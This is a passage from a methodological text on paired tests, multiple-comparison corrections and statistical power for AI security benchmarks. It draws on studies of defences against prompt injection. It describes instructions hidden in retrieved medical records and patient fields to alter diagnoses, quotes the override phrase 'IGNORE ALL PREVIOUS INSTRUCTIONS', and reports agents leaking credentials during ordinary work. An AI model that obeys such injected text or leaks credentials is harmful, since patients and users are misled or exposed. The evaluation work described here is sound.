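- If Defence A stopped seven attacks and let no new ones through, b is 7 and c is 0. The p-value is 2 × (½)⁷, or 0.016.
- If nine attacks succeeded only without the defence and two only with it, the p-value is 0.065. This is roughly the pattern to expect if an attack's result in one configuration says nothing about its result in the other.
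- In the most mixed case, with 13 and 6, the p-value is 0.17.

The same two percentages can therefore reflect fairly strong evidence of a difference or very little. A paper that reuses its attacks should report the discordant counts, because readers can't calculate them from the two success rates alone. As with the paired bootstrap, pairing usually makes the comparison more precise.

### A paired test of a healthcare agent

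Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, applied McNemar's test to an application that writes medical reports. Originally, one agent had access to every tool and all the data. Kearns used TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research firm Gartner, to redesign the application. The new version divides the work among specialised agents, limits the tools each may call and builds prompts on the server, where users cannot edit them.

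Two kinds of attack applied to both designs. One hid instructions in X-ray records that the system retrieves for reference, and the other hid them in free-text fields of the patient's record. Kearns wrote 20 attacks of each kind and ran each one once on five models under both designs. For each kind of attack, this gives 20 trials per model and design, and 100 pairs of trials that differ only in the design.

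| Attack route | Original design | Redesign | Stopped by redesign | Newly successful | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | 31% | 10% | 22 | 1 | 0.000006 |
| Free-text fields | 42% | 25% | 21 | 4 | 0.0009 |

A paired interval uses the 100 individual differences, each 1, 0 or −1. The interval for the reduction is 12.5 to 29.5 percentage points for retrieved records and 7.7 to 26.3 for free-text fields. In the second row, using Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, would raise the p-value from 0.0009 to about 0.02.

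These figures treat the 100 pairs as independent, but they come from only 20 attacks, each repeated on five models. Kearns therefore added a sign test with one result per attack. For each attack, it compares the number of models on which the attack succeeded under the two designs, drops the ties and treats the rest as coin tosses. For retrieved records, 13 attacks succeeded on fewer models under the redesign, one on more and six on the same number, with a p-value of 0.002. For free-text fields, the corresponding counts were 10, two and eight, and the p-value rose to 0.039. The sign test discards some information, since a fall from five models to none counts the same as a fall from three to two, but it does not treat five runs of one attack as five independent attacks.

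The result for free-text fields depends heavily on two attacks. Both used stock phrases such as "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS", and an input filter rejected them before any model read them. Kearns reports a McNemar p-value of 0.019 without these two attacks. Kearns does not repeat the sign test, which would then have a split of 8, 2 and 8 and a p-value of 0.11. The evidence that the rest of the redesign protects these fields is therefore weak.

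Results for single models are weaker still. Kearns identifies the five trials in which an attack succeeded only under the redesign, so a reader can work out the discordant pairs for every model. For retrieved records they are:

| Model | Original design | Redesign | Stopped / newly successful | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 7 / 0 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6 / 0 | 0.031 |
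| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 / 0 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 / 0 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 / 1 | 0.63 |

The success rate fell for all five models, so the results should not be read as showing that the redesign protects only the first two. With five or fewer discordant pairs, McNemar's p-value cannot go below 0.0625, however well the defence works. Only four attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded without the redesign. Kearns describes the figures for single models as indicative and does not rank the models on them.

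The overall reduction of 17 points also differed greatly by kind of attack. Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, so this analysis is exploratory. Free-text attacks that tried to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials under the original design and 22 of 30 under the redesign, with four stopped and three newly successful. All other free-text attacks, such as those that tried to extract data or misuse tools, fell from 19 successes in 70 trials to 3. Kearns suggests that the redesign restricts what an injected instruction can reach, but the agent writing the report still has to read the doctor's notes, where a false diagnosis looks like part of its task.

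## Bonferroni correction, its alternatives and the choice of family

Each of the six pairwise tests in the example table could produce a false positive. Corrections for multiple comparisons limit this risk across a set of tests, but they also make real differences harder to detect. The correction depends on which tests belong in the set, and statisticians disagree about that.

### How false findings accumulate

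Suppose that no real differences exist and each test has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If the tests are independent, all m of them avoid a false finding with probability 0.95ᵐ, so the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

This probability is 26% for 6 tests and 60% for 18. Statisticians call the set of tests a family and the probability the family-wise error rate.

Tests in a results table are seldom independent. Each configuration in the example appears in three of the six pairs, so a lucky run for Defence C would exaggerate its advantage over all three others. If each test had a 5% false positive rate, the family-wise error rate could range from 5%, if the false positives always occurred together, to 30%, if no two ever did. With groups of 20 and a true rate of 50%, Fisher's test gives a false positive only 2.0% of the time, so six such tests would produce at least one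 false positive in at most 12% of experiments.

The average number of false findings does not depend on how the tests are related. If all 60 of Han's combinations had the same true rate, testing all 1,770 pairs at a 5% false positive rate would produce an average of about 88 false differences.

### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction tests each of m comparisons at 0.05/m, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. According to *Etymologia* (2015), the correction is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni but was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn.

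The proof rests on the union inequality. For any events E₁ to Eₘ,

P(at least one of E₁, …, Eₘ) ≤ P(E₁) + … + P(Eₘ)

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen in it. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, apply this to M tests, of which M₀ compare things that do not differ. Only those M₀ tests can produce a false finding, and each does so with probability at most 0.05/M. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore at most M₀ × 0.05/M, which cannot exceed 0.05.

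This argument does not require the tests to be independent. It holds when they share a control group, a model or a set of prompts, provided each p-value is valid on its own. It also holds regardless of how many of the differences are real. Independence affects only how far the family-wise error rate falls below 5%. Six independent tests at 0.05/6 have a rate of 4.9%, whereas six tests that nearly duplicate one another would have a rate close to 0.8%.

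In the example table, the threshold for six comparisons is 0.05/6, or 0.00833. The p-value for the comparison of Defences A and C is 0.00832, so the difference is just significant. Adding one more comparison to the family would lower the threshold to 0.00714, and the same result of 7 successes against 0 would no longer be significant. The p-values for no defence against B and against C are well below the threshold, and the other three comparisons are not significant.

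Researchers often report the correction as an adjusted p-value, which is the ordinary p-value multiplied by m and capped at 1. Readers can compare it directly with 0.05. For A and C, the adjusted p-value is 0.0499.

### Holm's step-down method

Sture Holm published a refinement in 1979 that gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
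2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all later ones are non-significant.

For the six pairs, 0.0000033 passes at 0.00833, 0.0011 passes at 0.01, and 0.0083 passes at 0.0125. The next p-value, 0.056 for no defence and Defence A, is above 0.0167, so the procedure stops. Holm finds the same three differences as Bonferroni, but the p-value for A and C is now well below its threshold instead of just under it. That result would remain significant if two comparisons with large p-values were added, but not three.

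Holm's method can safely raise the threshold after each finding. Suppose m₀ of the comparisons involve no real difference. Just before the first false finding, all findings so far are real differences, so at least m₀ comparisons remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the m₀ comparisons with no real difference to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. By the union inequality, the probability of that is at most 5%.

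Holm's method also has adjusted p-values. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, gives the formula for the j-th smallest of m p-values:

adjusted p₍ⱼ₎ = min{1, max over ℓ ≤ j of (m − ℓ + 1) · p₍ℓ₎}

The maximum ensures that no comparison gets a smaller adjusted value than one ranked ahead of it. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, called Holm's method "uniformly better" than Bonferroni and suggested that researchers had neglected it because Holm described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses instead of p-values. For tests, Bonferroni keeps one small advantage. Both methods limit the chance of any false finding to 0.05, but only Bonferroni guarantees the same limit on the average number of false findings.

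With Holm's method, the verdict on one pair can depend on unrelated results. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) demonstrates this with real benchmark results, where adding or removing other systems changes whether two classifiers differ significantly. The same happens in the example table, where Boschloo's test gives a p-value of 0.038 for no defence and Defence A. If the testers had never tried Defence B, there would be three pairs. The other two would be significant, so the threshold for 0.038 would be 0.05, and Defence A would be significantly better than no defence. With B in the table, the threshold is 0.0167 and the difference is not significant, even though the data for A and no defence are the same.

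### Benjamini-Hochberg and the false discovery rate

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a method that controls the false discovery rate, the average share of announced differences that are false (counted as zero when there are no announcements). A false discovery rate of 5% allows about five false differences among 100 announced, whereas the Bonferroni and Holm corrections are designed to produce none in 95% of experiments.

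The procedure sorts the p-values and compares the j-th smallest with 0.05 × j/m. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then declares that comparison and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds. In the example, the thresholds are 0.0083, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.05, and the third-smallest p-value is the largest that passes.

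| Comparison | Fisher p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm-adjusted | Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence and C | 0.0000033 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| No defence and B | 0.0011 | 0.0064 | 0.0053 | 0.0032 |
| A and C | 0.0083 | 0.0499 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| No defence and A | 0.056 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.084 |
| B and C | 0.23 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 0.27 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

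The same three differences are significant under all three methods here. Benjamini-Hochberg has the widest margin, since the result for A and C would remain significant in a family of 18 if the 12 additional p-values were all large.

The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg, unlike the Bonferroni bound, requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Pairs that share a configuration do not clearly meet that condition. A stricter version by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli works under any dependence. It multiplies the adjusted p-values by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six comparisons. The adjusted p-value for A and C becomes 0.041, which still passes.

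A low false discovery rate is little evidence that any particular finding is true. Suppose a table has 20 independent comparisons, 15 with differences so obvious that they always pass and 5 with no real difference. Benjamini-Hochberg then tests the smallest p-value of the five at 0.05 × 16/20, or 0.04, and at least one of the five passes in about 18% of experiments. The false discovery rate is still only about 1%, because a single false finding is counted alongside 15 true ones. Holm would test the smallest p-value of the five at 0.01 and make a mistake in about 5% of experiments. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, adding many easy comparisons with an undefended model therefore makes doubtful differences between defences more likely to pass. The method suits a first screen of hundreds of attacks, where follow-up tests will catch the mistakes, but it is a poor basis for choosing a single defence to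 deploy.

Hierarchical models estimate all the rates together and pull extreme results towards the average, instead of setting a stricter significance threshold for each test.

### Simultaneous confidence intervals

The same problem affects confidence intervals. If four independent intervals each have exactly 95% coverage, all four contain their true rates in only 81% of experiments. Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the four intervals, so each has a confidence level of 98.75%, and 0.00625 replaces 0.025 in each tail of the Clopper-Pearson calculation. For Defence C, the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.00625^(1/20), or 22.4%.

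| Configuration | Successes in 20 trials | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14 | 45.7% to 88.1% | 39.9% to 91.2% |
| Defence A | 7 | 15.4% to 59.2% | 11.9% to 64.9% |
| Defence B | 3 | 3.2% to 37.9% | 1.9% to 44.0% |
| Defence C | 0 | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 22.4% |

A reader who would have been interested only in Defence C, whatever the results, can use the upper limit of 16.8%. The limit needs to be 22.4% if the reader chose the defence because it had the lowest rate in the table, since picking the lowest of four rates makes it more likely that the quoted limit is too low by chance.

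Papers often print ordinary 95% intervals beside Bonferroni-corrected tests, and the two can appear to conflict. Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference between no defence and Defence A excludes zero, but the 99.17% interval, which allows for six comparisons, runs from −5.6 to 62.9 percentage points. The 95% interval describes this difference by itself, while the wider one belongs to a set of six that should all contain their true differences in at least about 95% of experiments. Researchers can reasonably report either, but they should label which one it is, because a reader who judges significance from ordinary intervals is no longer correcting for multiple comparisons.

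Bonferroni is less powerful than Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg, but it is the easiest correction to use for a table that needs intervals as well as tests. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, points out that matching intervals exist for Bonferroni whether or not a result is significant. The standard intervals that match Holm's method give no useful limit for the differences that are significant under that method. Intervals designed for Benjamini-Hochberg cover only the comparisons it selects, and few researchers use them.

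### The case against routine correction

Some epidemiologists reject these corrections in almost all circumstances. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) objects that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis" in which chance is the default explanation for everything observed. He argues that empirical researchers instead assume nature follows regular laws. In his view, adjustment therefore hides real associations, and scientists should not avoid promising leads just because some will turn out to be wrong.

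Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that the correction makes the interpretation of one result depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. For example, a patient's blood count that is abnormally low on its own might pass as normal if the doctor had also ordered a platelet count. A seventh comparison would likewise make the comparison of A and C non-significant without changing any of its 40 trials.

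Perneger also asks which tests belong to the family. The family might include unpublished tests, later papers on the same data, or every test in a researcher's career. If corrections became routine, cynical researchers could publish one p-value at a time to escape them. Perneger recommends that researchers describe which tests they performed and why, and let readers judge.

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answers each of these arguments. Perneger made a mathematical mistake about the universal null hypothesis when he wrote that a significant result after correction shows only that some difference exists, not which one. As the proof above shows, Bonferroni controls false findings however many of the differences are real, so a researcher can name the comparison that passed. Without correction, two comparisons with no real difference are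 enough to nearly double the chance of a false finding, even if all the other differences are real.

Frane responds to the concern about missed findings by arguing that any test finds more if researchers accept more errors, and that the proper remedy is a larger sample. If that is too expensive, researchers can describe a pattern without claiming to have established it. This is sound advice for security benchmarks, although a team with 20 trials per cell will often have to settle for describing the pattern.

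Frane accepts that choosing a family involves judgement but denies that it is arbitrary. Researchers also use judgement to choose a sample size or the smallest effect worth detecting. Correcting over an entire career and treating every test as if it were the only one would both be extreme.

The disagreement about correction is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Perneger considers correction sensible when researchers repeat the same test in many subgroups without a prior reason to expect differences between them, and acceptable when they search for associations without a hypothesis. Many security tables fit one of these descriptions. For example, a benchmark that tests one defence against ten kinds of attack and highlights the kinds where the defence worked repeats one test in ten subgroups.

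### Whose family counts

Even researchers who accept correction can reach different conclusions from the same data. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for an index of physical functioning, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had declared that index their main interest in advance, it would have needed no correction. If they had instead given only that variable to another group to study, that group could have treated 0.007 as a single significant result. But if the researchers had approached that group because the result looked good, the correction would apply again.

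Pawitan and Sjölander trace the puzzle to two uses of the p-value. It can measure how far one dataset departs from a hypothesis, which does not depend on other tests. Researchers can also use it to control errors over repeated studies, in which case it depends on what they would have done in each repetition, including which results they would have chosen to report.

It therefore makes sense to match the family to the claim. The claim that at least one of three defences beats no defence could rest on a false positive in any of three tests, so it needs a correction for three tests. A developer who already uses Defence A and only wants to know whether Defence C is better needs one test and no correction, whatever other comparisons are in the table. A paper has readers with both kinds of question, so it should give the unadjusted p-values, the number of tests and the corrected results for its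 own main claim. Readers can then multiply the unadjusted p-values by the size of the family that fits their purpose.

### Plans fixed in advance

A plan written before the experiment stops researchers from choosing the family that gives the best result. If the testers had planned only to compare each defence with no defence, there would have been three tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167. Defences B and C would have passed, A would have failed with a p-value of 0.056, and the testers could not have made a confirmed claim about A against C. If they had instead dropped the other three comparisons after seeing the results, the 0.0167 threshold would not guarantee a family-wise error rate of at most 5%.

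A plan can also set the order of the tests. The testers could test C against no defence first, then B, then A, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The family-wise error rate stays at 5%, because any false finding requires the first useless defence in the sequence to pass its test. In this order, C and B pass and A fails. If the testers had put A first, they would have stopped immediately and confirmed no defence, not even C.

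Planned tests need correction too. Frane finds no scientific basis for the common textbook advice that they are exempt, since 20 planned tests of useless defences produce as many false positives as 20 unplanned ones. When tests are planned, however, researchers know how many there are. If researchers instead explore freely and then correct only for the five tests they report, they ignore the others they would have reported had the results looked better.

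*Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) states that the registered analysis, not which comparisons came out favourably, determines what forms a family. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), a study of how well models diagnose failures in operational systems, discloses that it defined its families after the fact. One of its comparisons has a p-value of 0.0248, which would be significant alone, but Holm's method raises it to 0.0744 within its family, and the paper reports that the result does not survive correction. These disclosures let readers see how much depends on the grouping.

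*EnvOS* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, registers two ways of grouping its tests for Holm's method, one within each block of the study and one across the whole paper. The paper-wide family has 12 tests, so its first threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.00417. If all eight discordant pairs in a comparison favour one side, McNemar's p-value is 0.0078, which would pass the first step in a family of up to six tests but not in the family of 12. It could still pass later in the larger family, with an adjusted value of 0.047, if six comparisons with smaller p-values had passed first. The paper plans to mark any result that is significant within its block but not across the paper, which is more informative than reporting significance for only one family.

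### Bonferroni in product experiments

Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, argues that Bonferroni's reputation for severity comes largely from counting the wrong tests. Companies test a change on some users and compare many measures with those of a control group. The change goes ahead if at least one "success metric" improves and every "guardrail metric", such as the crash rate, stays acceptable. A false positive on any success metric can lead a company to launch a useless change, so those tests need a correction. Each guardrail is another condition the change must meet, so adding guardrails cannot make a mistaken launch more likely. With 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails, the threshold is therefore 0.05/2 (0.025), not 0.05/12 (about 0.004).

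The same reasoning applies to security. A team might adopt a defence if it reduces at least one of four kinds of attack and does not disrupt any of ten sets of legitimate tasks. Only the four attack tests need correction, so the threshold for each is 0.0125. If the team instead requires a significant reduction in all four kinds, no correction is needed. A defence that does not reduce one of the kinds would then be adopted only if it passed that test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time.

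Schultzberg's conclusion that guardrails need no correction holds, but one step in the argument is weak. Schultzberg treats launching a change as correct if it truly improves a success metric, even if it passes a guardrail by mistake. A security team would disagree if the defence blocked attacks but also broke the product. Correction is still unnecessary because a defence that truly fails a guardrail can go ahead only if that particular test wrongly passes it, and the test's own 5% limit already covers this error. The exemption applies only to the decision to launch, so a team that would abandon a defence over any one bad guardrail result needs to correct for all of them, as Schultzberg acknowledges.

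Schultzberg also objects to controlling the false discovery rate in this setting. An earlier analysis of nearly 5,000 effects in product experiments estimated that about 70% of tested changes had no effect, and that single tests at the 5% level already gave false discovery rates of 18% to 25%. More lenient thresholds would add false findings, each leading a team to launch a useless change. How far this applies to AI defences depends on how many of them work, which nobody has measured in the same way.

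Using Bonferroni appears to lose only a modest amount of statistical power. Schultzberg estimates from simulations and 1,296 Spotify experiments that Holm's method and the related, more powerful Hommel's method would raise the share of changes that go ahead by 4 to 5 percentage points if the family contains only success metrics. The gain is close to zero if few changes have real effects. These figures come from a platform that supports only Bonferroni, and from experiments with far more observations than a security table with 20 trials per cell.

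### Correction in three security studies

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure how often agents copy passwords and keys from one system to another during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They sort their tasks into nine routes, such as copying from a browser to a local file. For each route, they use Fisher's test to compare 39 runs in a "risky" environment, which contains realistic credentials, with 36 control runs.

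Of the nine tests, two are significant under Bonferroni correction, three would be under Holm's method, and four would be under Benjamini-Hochberg. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0056, and two routes have p-values below 0.001. File-to-file copying, where credentials spread in 12 of 39 risky runs and 2 of 36 control runs, has a p-value of 0.007 (0.0068 before rounding). This is above the Bonferroni threshold but below Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value, which is 0.05/7, or 0.0071. The fourth route, from databases to files, has a p-value of 0.013 and would be significant only under Benjamini-Hochberg.

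Li and colleagues leave the main table uncorrected and report the Bonferroni threshold in the text. One reason they give is that they defined the nine routes in advance, but Frane rejects this exemption for planned tests. Planning fixes the family size, but the family still contains nine tests. Their better reason is that their main finding, the large difference in rates between routes (0% to 74%), does not depend on any single test.

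The control group is a more serious problem than the missing correction, and correcting for nine comparisons would not fix it. The study's scoring rules count every run in the "benign" environment as having no leak, whatever the agent did. Those runs make up 15 of the 36 controls for each route. Without them, file-to-file copying has 2 leaks in 21 control runs, and Fisher's p-value rises from 0.0068 to 0.11. For the two strongest routes, the p-values become 0.024 and 0.051, so neither would pass the Bonferroni threshold. The remaining controls contain realistic credentials too, so a small difference is unsurprising.

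Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, omit the correction on the grounds that their study is exploratory. They asked three models to write encryption programs in Rust, using two algorithms and four prompt styles, with ten programs for each combination, and checked whether the 240 programs compiled. The three main tests give p-values of 0.911 for the choice of model, 0.002 for the prompt and below 0.001 for the algorithm. Multiplying these by three, as the correction requires, changes none of the conclusions.

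The correction matters more for comparisons between individual prompts. Programs compiled in only 4 of 60 attempts when the prompt asked the model to reason first, compared with 21, 17 and 14 of 60 for the other styles. Elsayed and colleagues report that the reasoning prompt was significantly worse in every comparison, with p < 0.001. The counts support that p-value only for the comparison with the style that had 21 successes. A chi-square test with continuity correction, which reproduces their result for the two algorithms, gives p-values of 0.0003, 0.004 and 0.02 for the three comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all six pairs of prompts raises the largest of these to 0.13, or to 0.06 if the test omits the continuity correction.

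Calling an analysis "exploratory" can justify reporting uncorrected p-values, as long as the researchers treat the results as leads to test again. Elsayed and colleagues do this for the interaction between model and algorithm, which they say needs confirmation, but they call the effect of the reasoning prompt "statistically conclusive". The comparison with 21 successes would survive the correction, so they could have corrected its p-value and kept the claim for that comparison.

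Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *PACE*, which presents a defence that checks each tool call just before an agent carries it out. Their appendix specifies McNemar's exact test with Holm's correction within each family, but they make no claims of statistical significance and present the attack success rates as descriptive. PACE has the lowest rate in 62 of 79 columns, each covering one attack group and model, ties for the lowest in 14 and is beaten in 3.

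Without significance claims there is nothing to correct, but readers may still treat each lowest rate as a win. On the WASP benchmark, the highest rate for any attack group against the OpenAI model falls from 4.76% to 0%, a difference of at most four of the benchmark's 84 attacks. The 79 columns also share models and defences, so the 62 wins are not independent pieces of evidence. With the discordant counts for each column, readers could run the tests specified in the appendix.

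## How few trials limit corrected tests

A stricter significance threshold can keep a small experiment from detecting a real effect in two ways. The threshold may be so strict that no possible result can pass it, which a reader can check with simple arithmetic. Or some results could pass but are unlikely even when the defence works well, and checking this requires an assumption about the true success rates.

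### The smallest attainable p-value

Counts are whole numbers, so an exact test can give only a limited set of p-values, and the smallest may be above the threshold. With n trials in each group, Fisher's exact test gives its smallest p-value when every attack succeeds without a defence and none succeeds with it. There are C(2n, n) ways to choose which n of the 2n trials succeed, and only one puts every success in the undefended group, so the one-sided p-value is 1/C(2n, n). The two-sided p-value is twice that, or 2/C(2n, n).

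| Trials per group | Smallest Fisher p-value | Largest family in which Bonferroni could find a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | None |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1 comparison |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.000011 | 4,618 |

With five trials per group and seven comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0071. No result can be significant at that threshold, even if a defence cuts successes from five out of five to zero. Holm's method starts at the same threshold, so no result can be significant under it either.

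The table assumes that the attack always works without a defence. A weaker attack raises the smallest possible p-value, because Fisher's test holds the total number of successes fixed and the most extreme result puts them all in one group. If an attack succeeds in 5 of 20 undefended trials, even a perfect defence gives a p-value of 0.047, which is significant only if it is the sole comparison. With 4 successes the p-value is 0.11, so no defence could show a significant benefit. A family of six comparisons needs at least 7 undefended successes, and a family of ten needs 8. In the example table, the comparison of Defences A and C has the smallest p-value possible for its seven successes, since all of them occurred with A.

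Testing strong models makes this problem worse. Of Rahman and Kim's 30 pairings, 25 had no successes, so 20 further trials with a defence could not have shown a benefit in those pairings.

For paired trials, the lowest possible p-value depends on the number of discordant pairs. If all d of them go in the same direction, McNemar's p-value is 2 × (½)ᵈ, so significance at 0.05 needs at least six. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect limits on who may ask them to do what, with 45 pairs of scenarios per cell. In one cell, Qwen 3.6 Plus was given extra information about each user's permissions. It then failed five legitimate requests that it had previously carried out, and carried out none that it had previously failed. The success rate fell by 11.1 percentage points and the bootstrap interval for the change, −20.0 to −2.2, excludes zero, but the p-value is 0.0625.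 For cells like this one, Siu and colleagues print an infinity sign as the minimum detectable difference, because five discordant pairs cannot produce a significant result.

The bootstrap is less reliable than McNemar's test here. If four of 45 pairs are discordant, all in the same direction, only about 1.5% of resamples contain no discordant pairs, so the bootstrap interval excludes zero even though McNemar's p-value is 0.125. Each of the benchmark's tables of paired results has 90 cells, so to reach significance after a Bonferroni correction across one table, a cell would need at least 12 discordant pairs, all in the same direction.

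### Tarone's method

In 1990, the statistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving comparisons that could never be significant out of the Bonferroni divisor. The union inequality adds up each test's chance of a false finding. As *CALDERA*, a paper on bacterial genetics, explains, a test whose smallest attainable p-value is above the threshold adds exactly zero to that sum. Lowering the divisor raises the threshold, however, which may bring some excluded tests back within reach. Tarone's procedure finds a divisor that allows for this:

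1. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, count the comparisons whose smallest attainable p-value is at most 0.05/k.
2. Stop at the first k for which the count is no larger than k.
3. Test every comparison at 0.05/k.

Suppose a team tests a defence against ten kinds of attack, running 20 new trials with the defence and 20 without it for each kind. Across both groups, the first four kinds have 14, 9, 7 and 5 successes, and the other six have four or fewer. The smallest attainable p-values for the first four are 0.0000033, 0.0012, 0.0083 and 0.047. Four comparisons can reach 0.05, which is too many for k = 1, and three can reach 0.025, which is too many for k = 2. Three can also reach 0.0167, so the procedure stops at k = 3. If all seven successes for the third kind occurred without the defence, its p-value of 0.0083 is below the 0.0167 threshold. Bonferroni would have required 0.005, and Holm's method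 would have required 0.00625 even after finding the first two differences.

The team may look at the totals without invalidating the test, because Fisher's test treats them as fixed. Excluding a comparison because its observed difference was small would break the guarantee. The proof also requires each comparison to have its own trials, so it does not cover the six pairs in the running example, which share groups. Their totals together reveal the individual counts. For example, the three pairs among no defence, A and B have totals of 21, 17 and 10, which imply 14 successes with no defence. Using Tarone's method with Boschloo's test gains nothing, because that test's smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of trials.

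*Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) describes a flaw in Tarone's procedure, where raising the overall error level can remove a finding. Suppose one comparison has a floor (the smallest p-value it can produce) of 0.047, and another has a p-value of 0.03 and a floor below 0.025. At an overall level of 5%, both comparisons could reach significance, so the procedure divides the level by two. The threshold is then 0.025, and the second comparison fails. At 4%, the procedure excludes the first comparison because its floor is too high, so the threshold is 0.04 and the second comparison passes. Gerhard Hommel and Frank Krummenauer fixed this by accepting any finding that passes at some level up to 5%. They also combined Tarone's idea with Holm's.

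Zhu and Guo's own method uses every attainable p-value instead of only the smallest. For each comparison, it calculates the probability of a p-value at least as small as the observed one if there were no difference. The sum of these probabilities is the adjusted p-value. For the seven successes in the example, this gives 0.012, compared with 0.083 under Bonferroni. Zhu and Guo prove that their method finds every difference Tarone's method finds.

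Tarone's method can have much more power than Bonferroni when there are many comparisons. Gutknecht and Wibral (2023), in *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, simulated comparisons of brain networks with sample sizes of 20 to 40. The number of possible connection patterns grew so fast that Bonferroni's power soon fell to exactly zero, while Tarone's method still found some differences. In an ordinary security table with 20 trials per group and strong attacks, however, every comparison can usually reach the significance threshold, so Tarone's method gives the same results as Bonferroni.

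### Power before and after correction

A test that can reach significance may still rarely do so. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Two groups of 20 have 441 possible pairs of counts, and the power of Fisher's test is the total probability, under the assumed true rates, of the pairs that give a significant result.

| True success rates | Power for one comparison | Power with Bonferroni for six |
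|---|---|---|
| 70% and 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 70% and 35% | 47% | 22% |
| 35% and 15% | 21% | 6% |

A defence that truly halves a 70% success rate would therefore fail a corrected test in nearly four out of five experiments. Even a perfect defence can fail the test if the attack happens to succeed in too few of the undefended trials. If the attack's true success rate is 30%, the undefended group reaches the 5 successes needed for significance in a single comparison in 76% of experiments, but reaches the 7 needed after correcting for six comparisons in only 39%.

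The minimum detectable difference reverses the question. It is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, it is approximately

z · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 · √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

where z is 1.96 for one comparison and 2.64 for six. The first term is the observed difference needed for significance, and the second adds enough margin for 80% of experiments to exceed it. Because p₁ and p₂ themselves depend on the difference, a spreadsheet has to find the answer by trial and error. Fisher's test is stricter than the normal approximation behind the formula, and adding 1/n corrects for most of this.

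The next table gives results for Fisher's test when the two rates are equally far above and below 50%, such as 74% and 26%. The figures for 10 and 20 trials come from exact calculation, and the others come from the formula with 1/n added.

| Trials per group | One comparison, in percentage points | Bonferroni for six, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 77 |
| 20 | 48 | 58 |
| 40 | 33 | 41 |
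| 100 | 21 | 25 |

Smaller differences are detectable when both rates are near 0% or both are near 100%. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of privacy leaks by computer-use agents, reports a minimum detectable difference of 11.7 points with 117 trials per group. The minimum would be about 18 points if the rates were on either side of 50%, so the lower figure presumably reflects a low leak rate in one group. A paper that reports a minimum detectable difference should state the rates it assumed.

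The number of trials a corrected test needs grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Keeping the same minimum detectable difference takes about 1.5 times as many trials for six comparisons as for one, 2.2 times as many for 60, and 3.2 times as many for the 1,770 pairs among Han's 60 combinations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows the same pattern for the 666 pairs among 37 models, where correction raises the difference detectable with 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. The cells in most security tables have too few trials for even one comparison, so they would still be too small without the correction.

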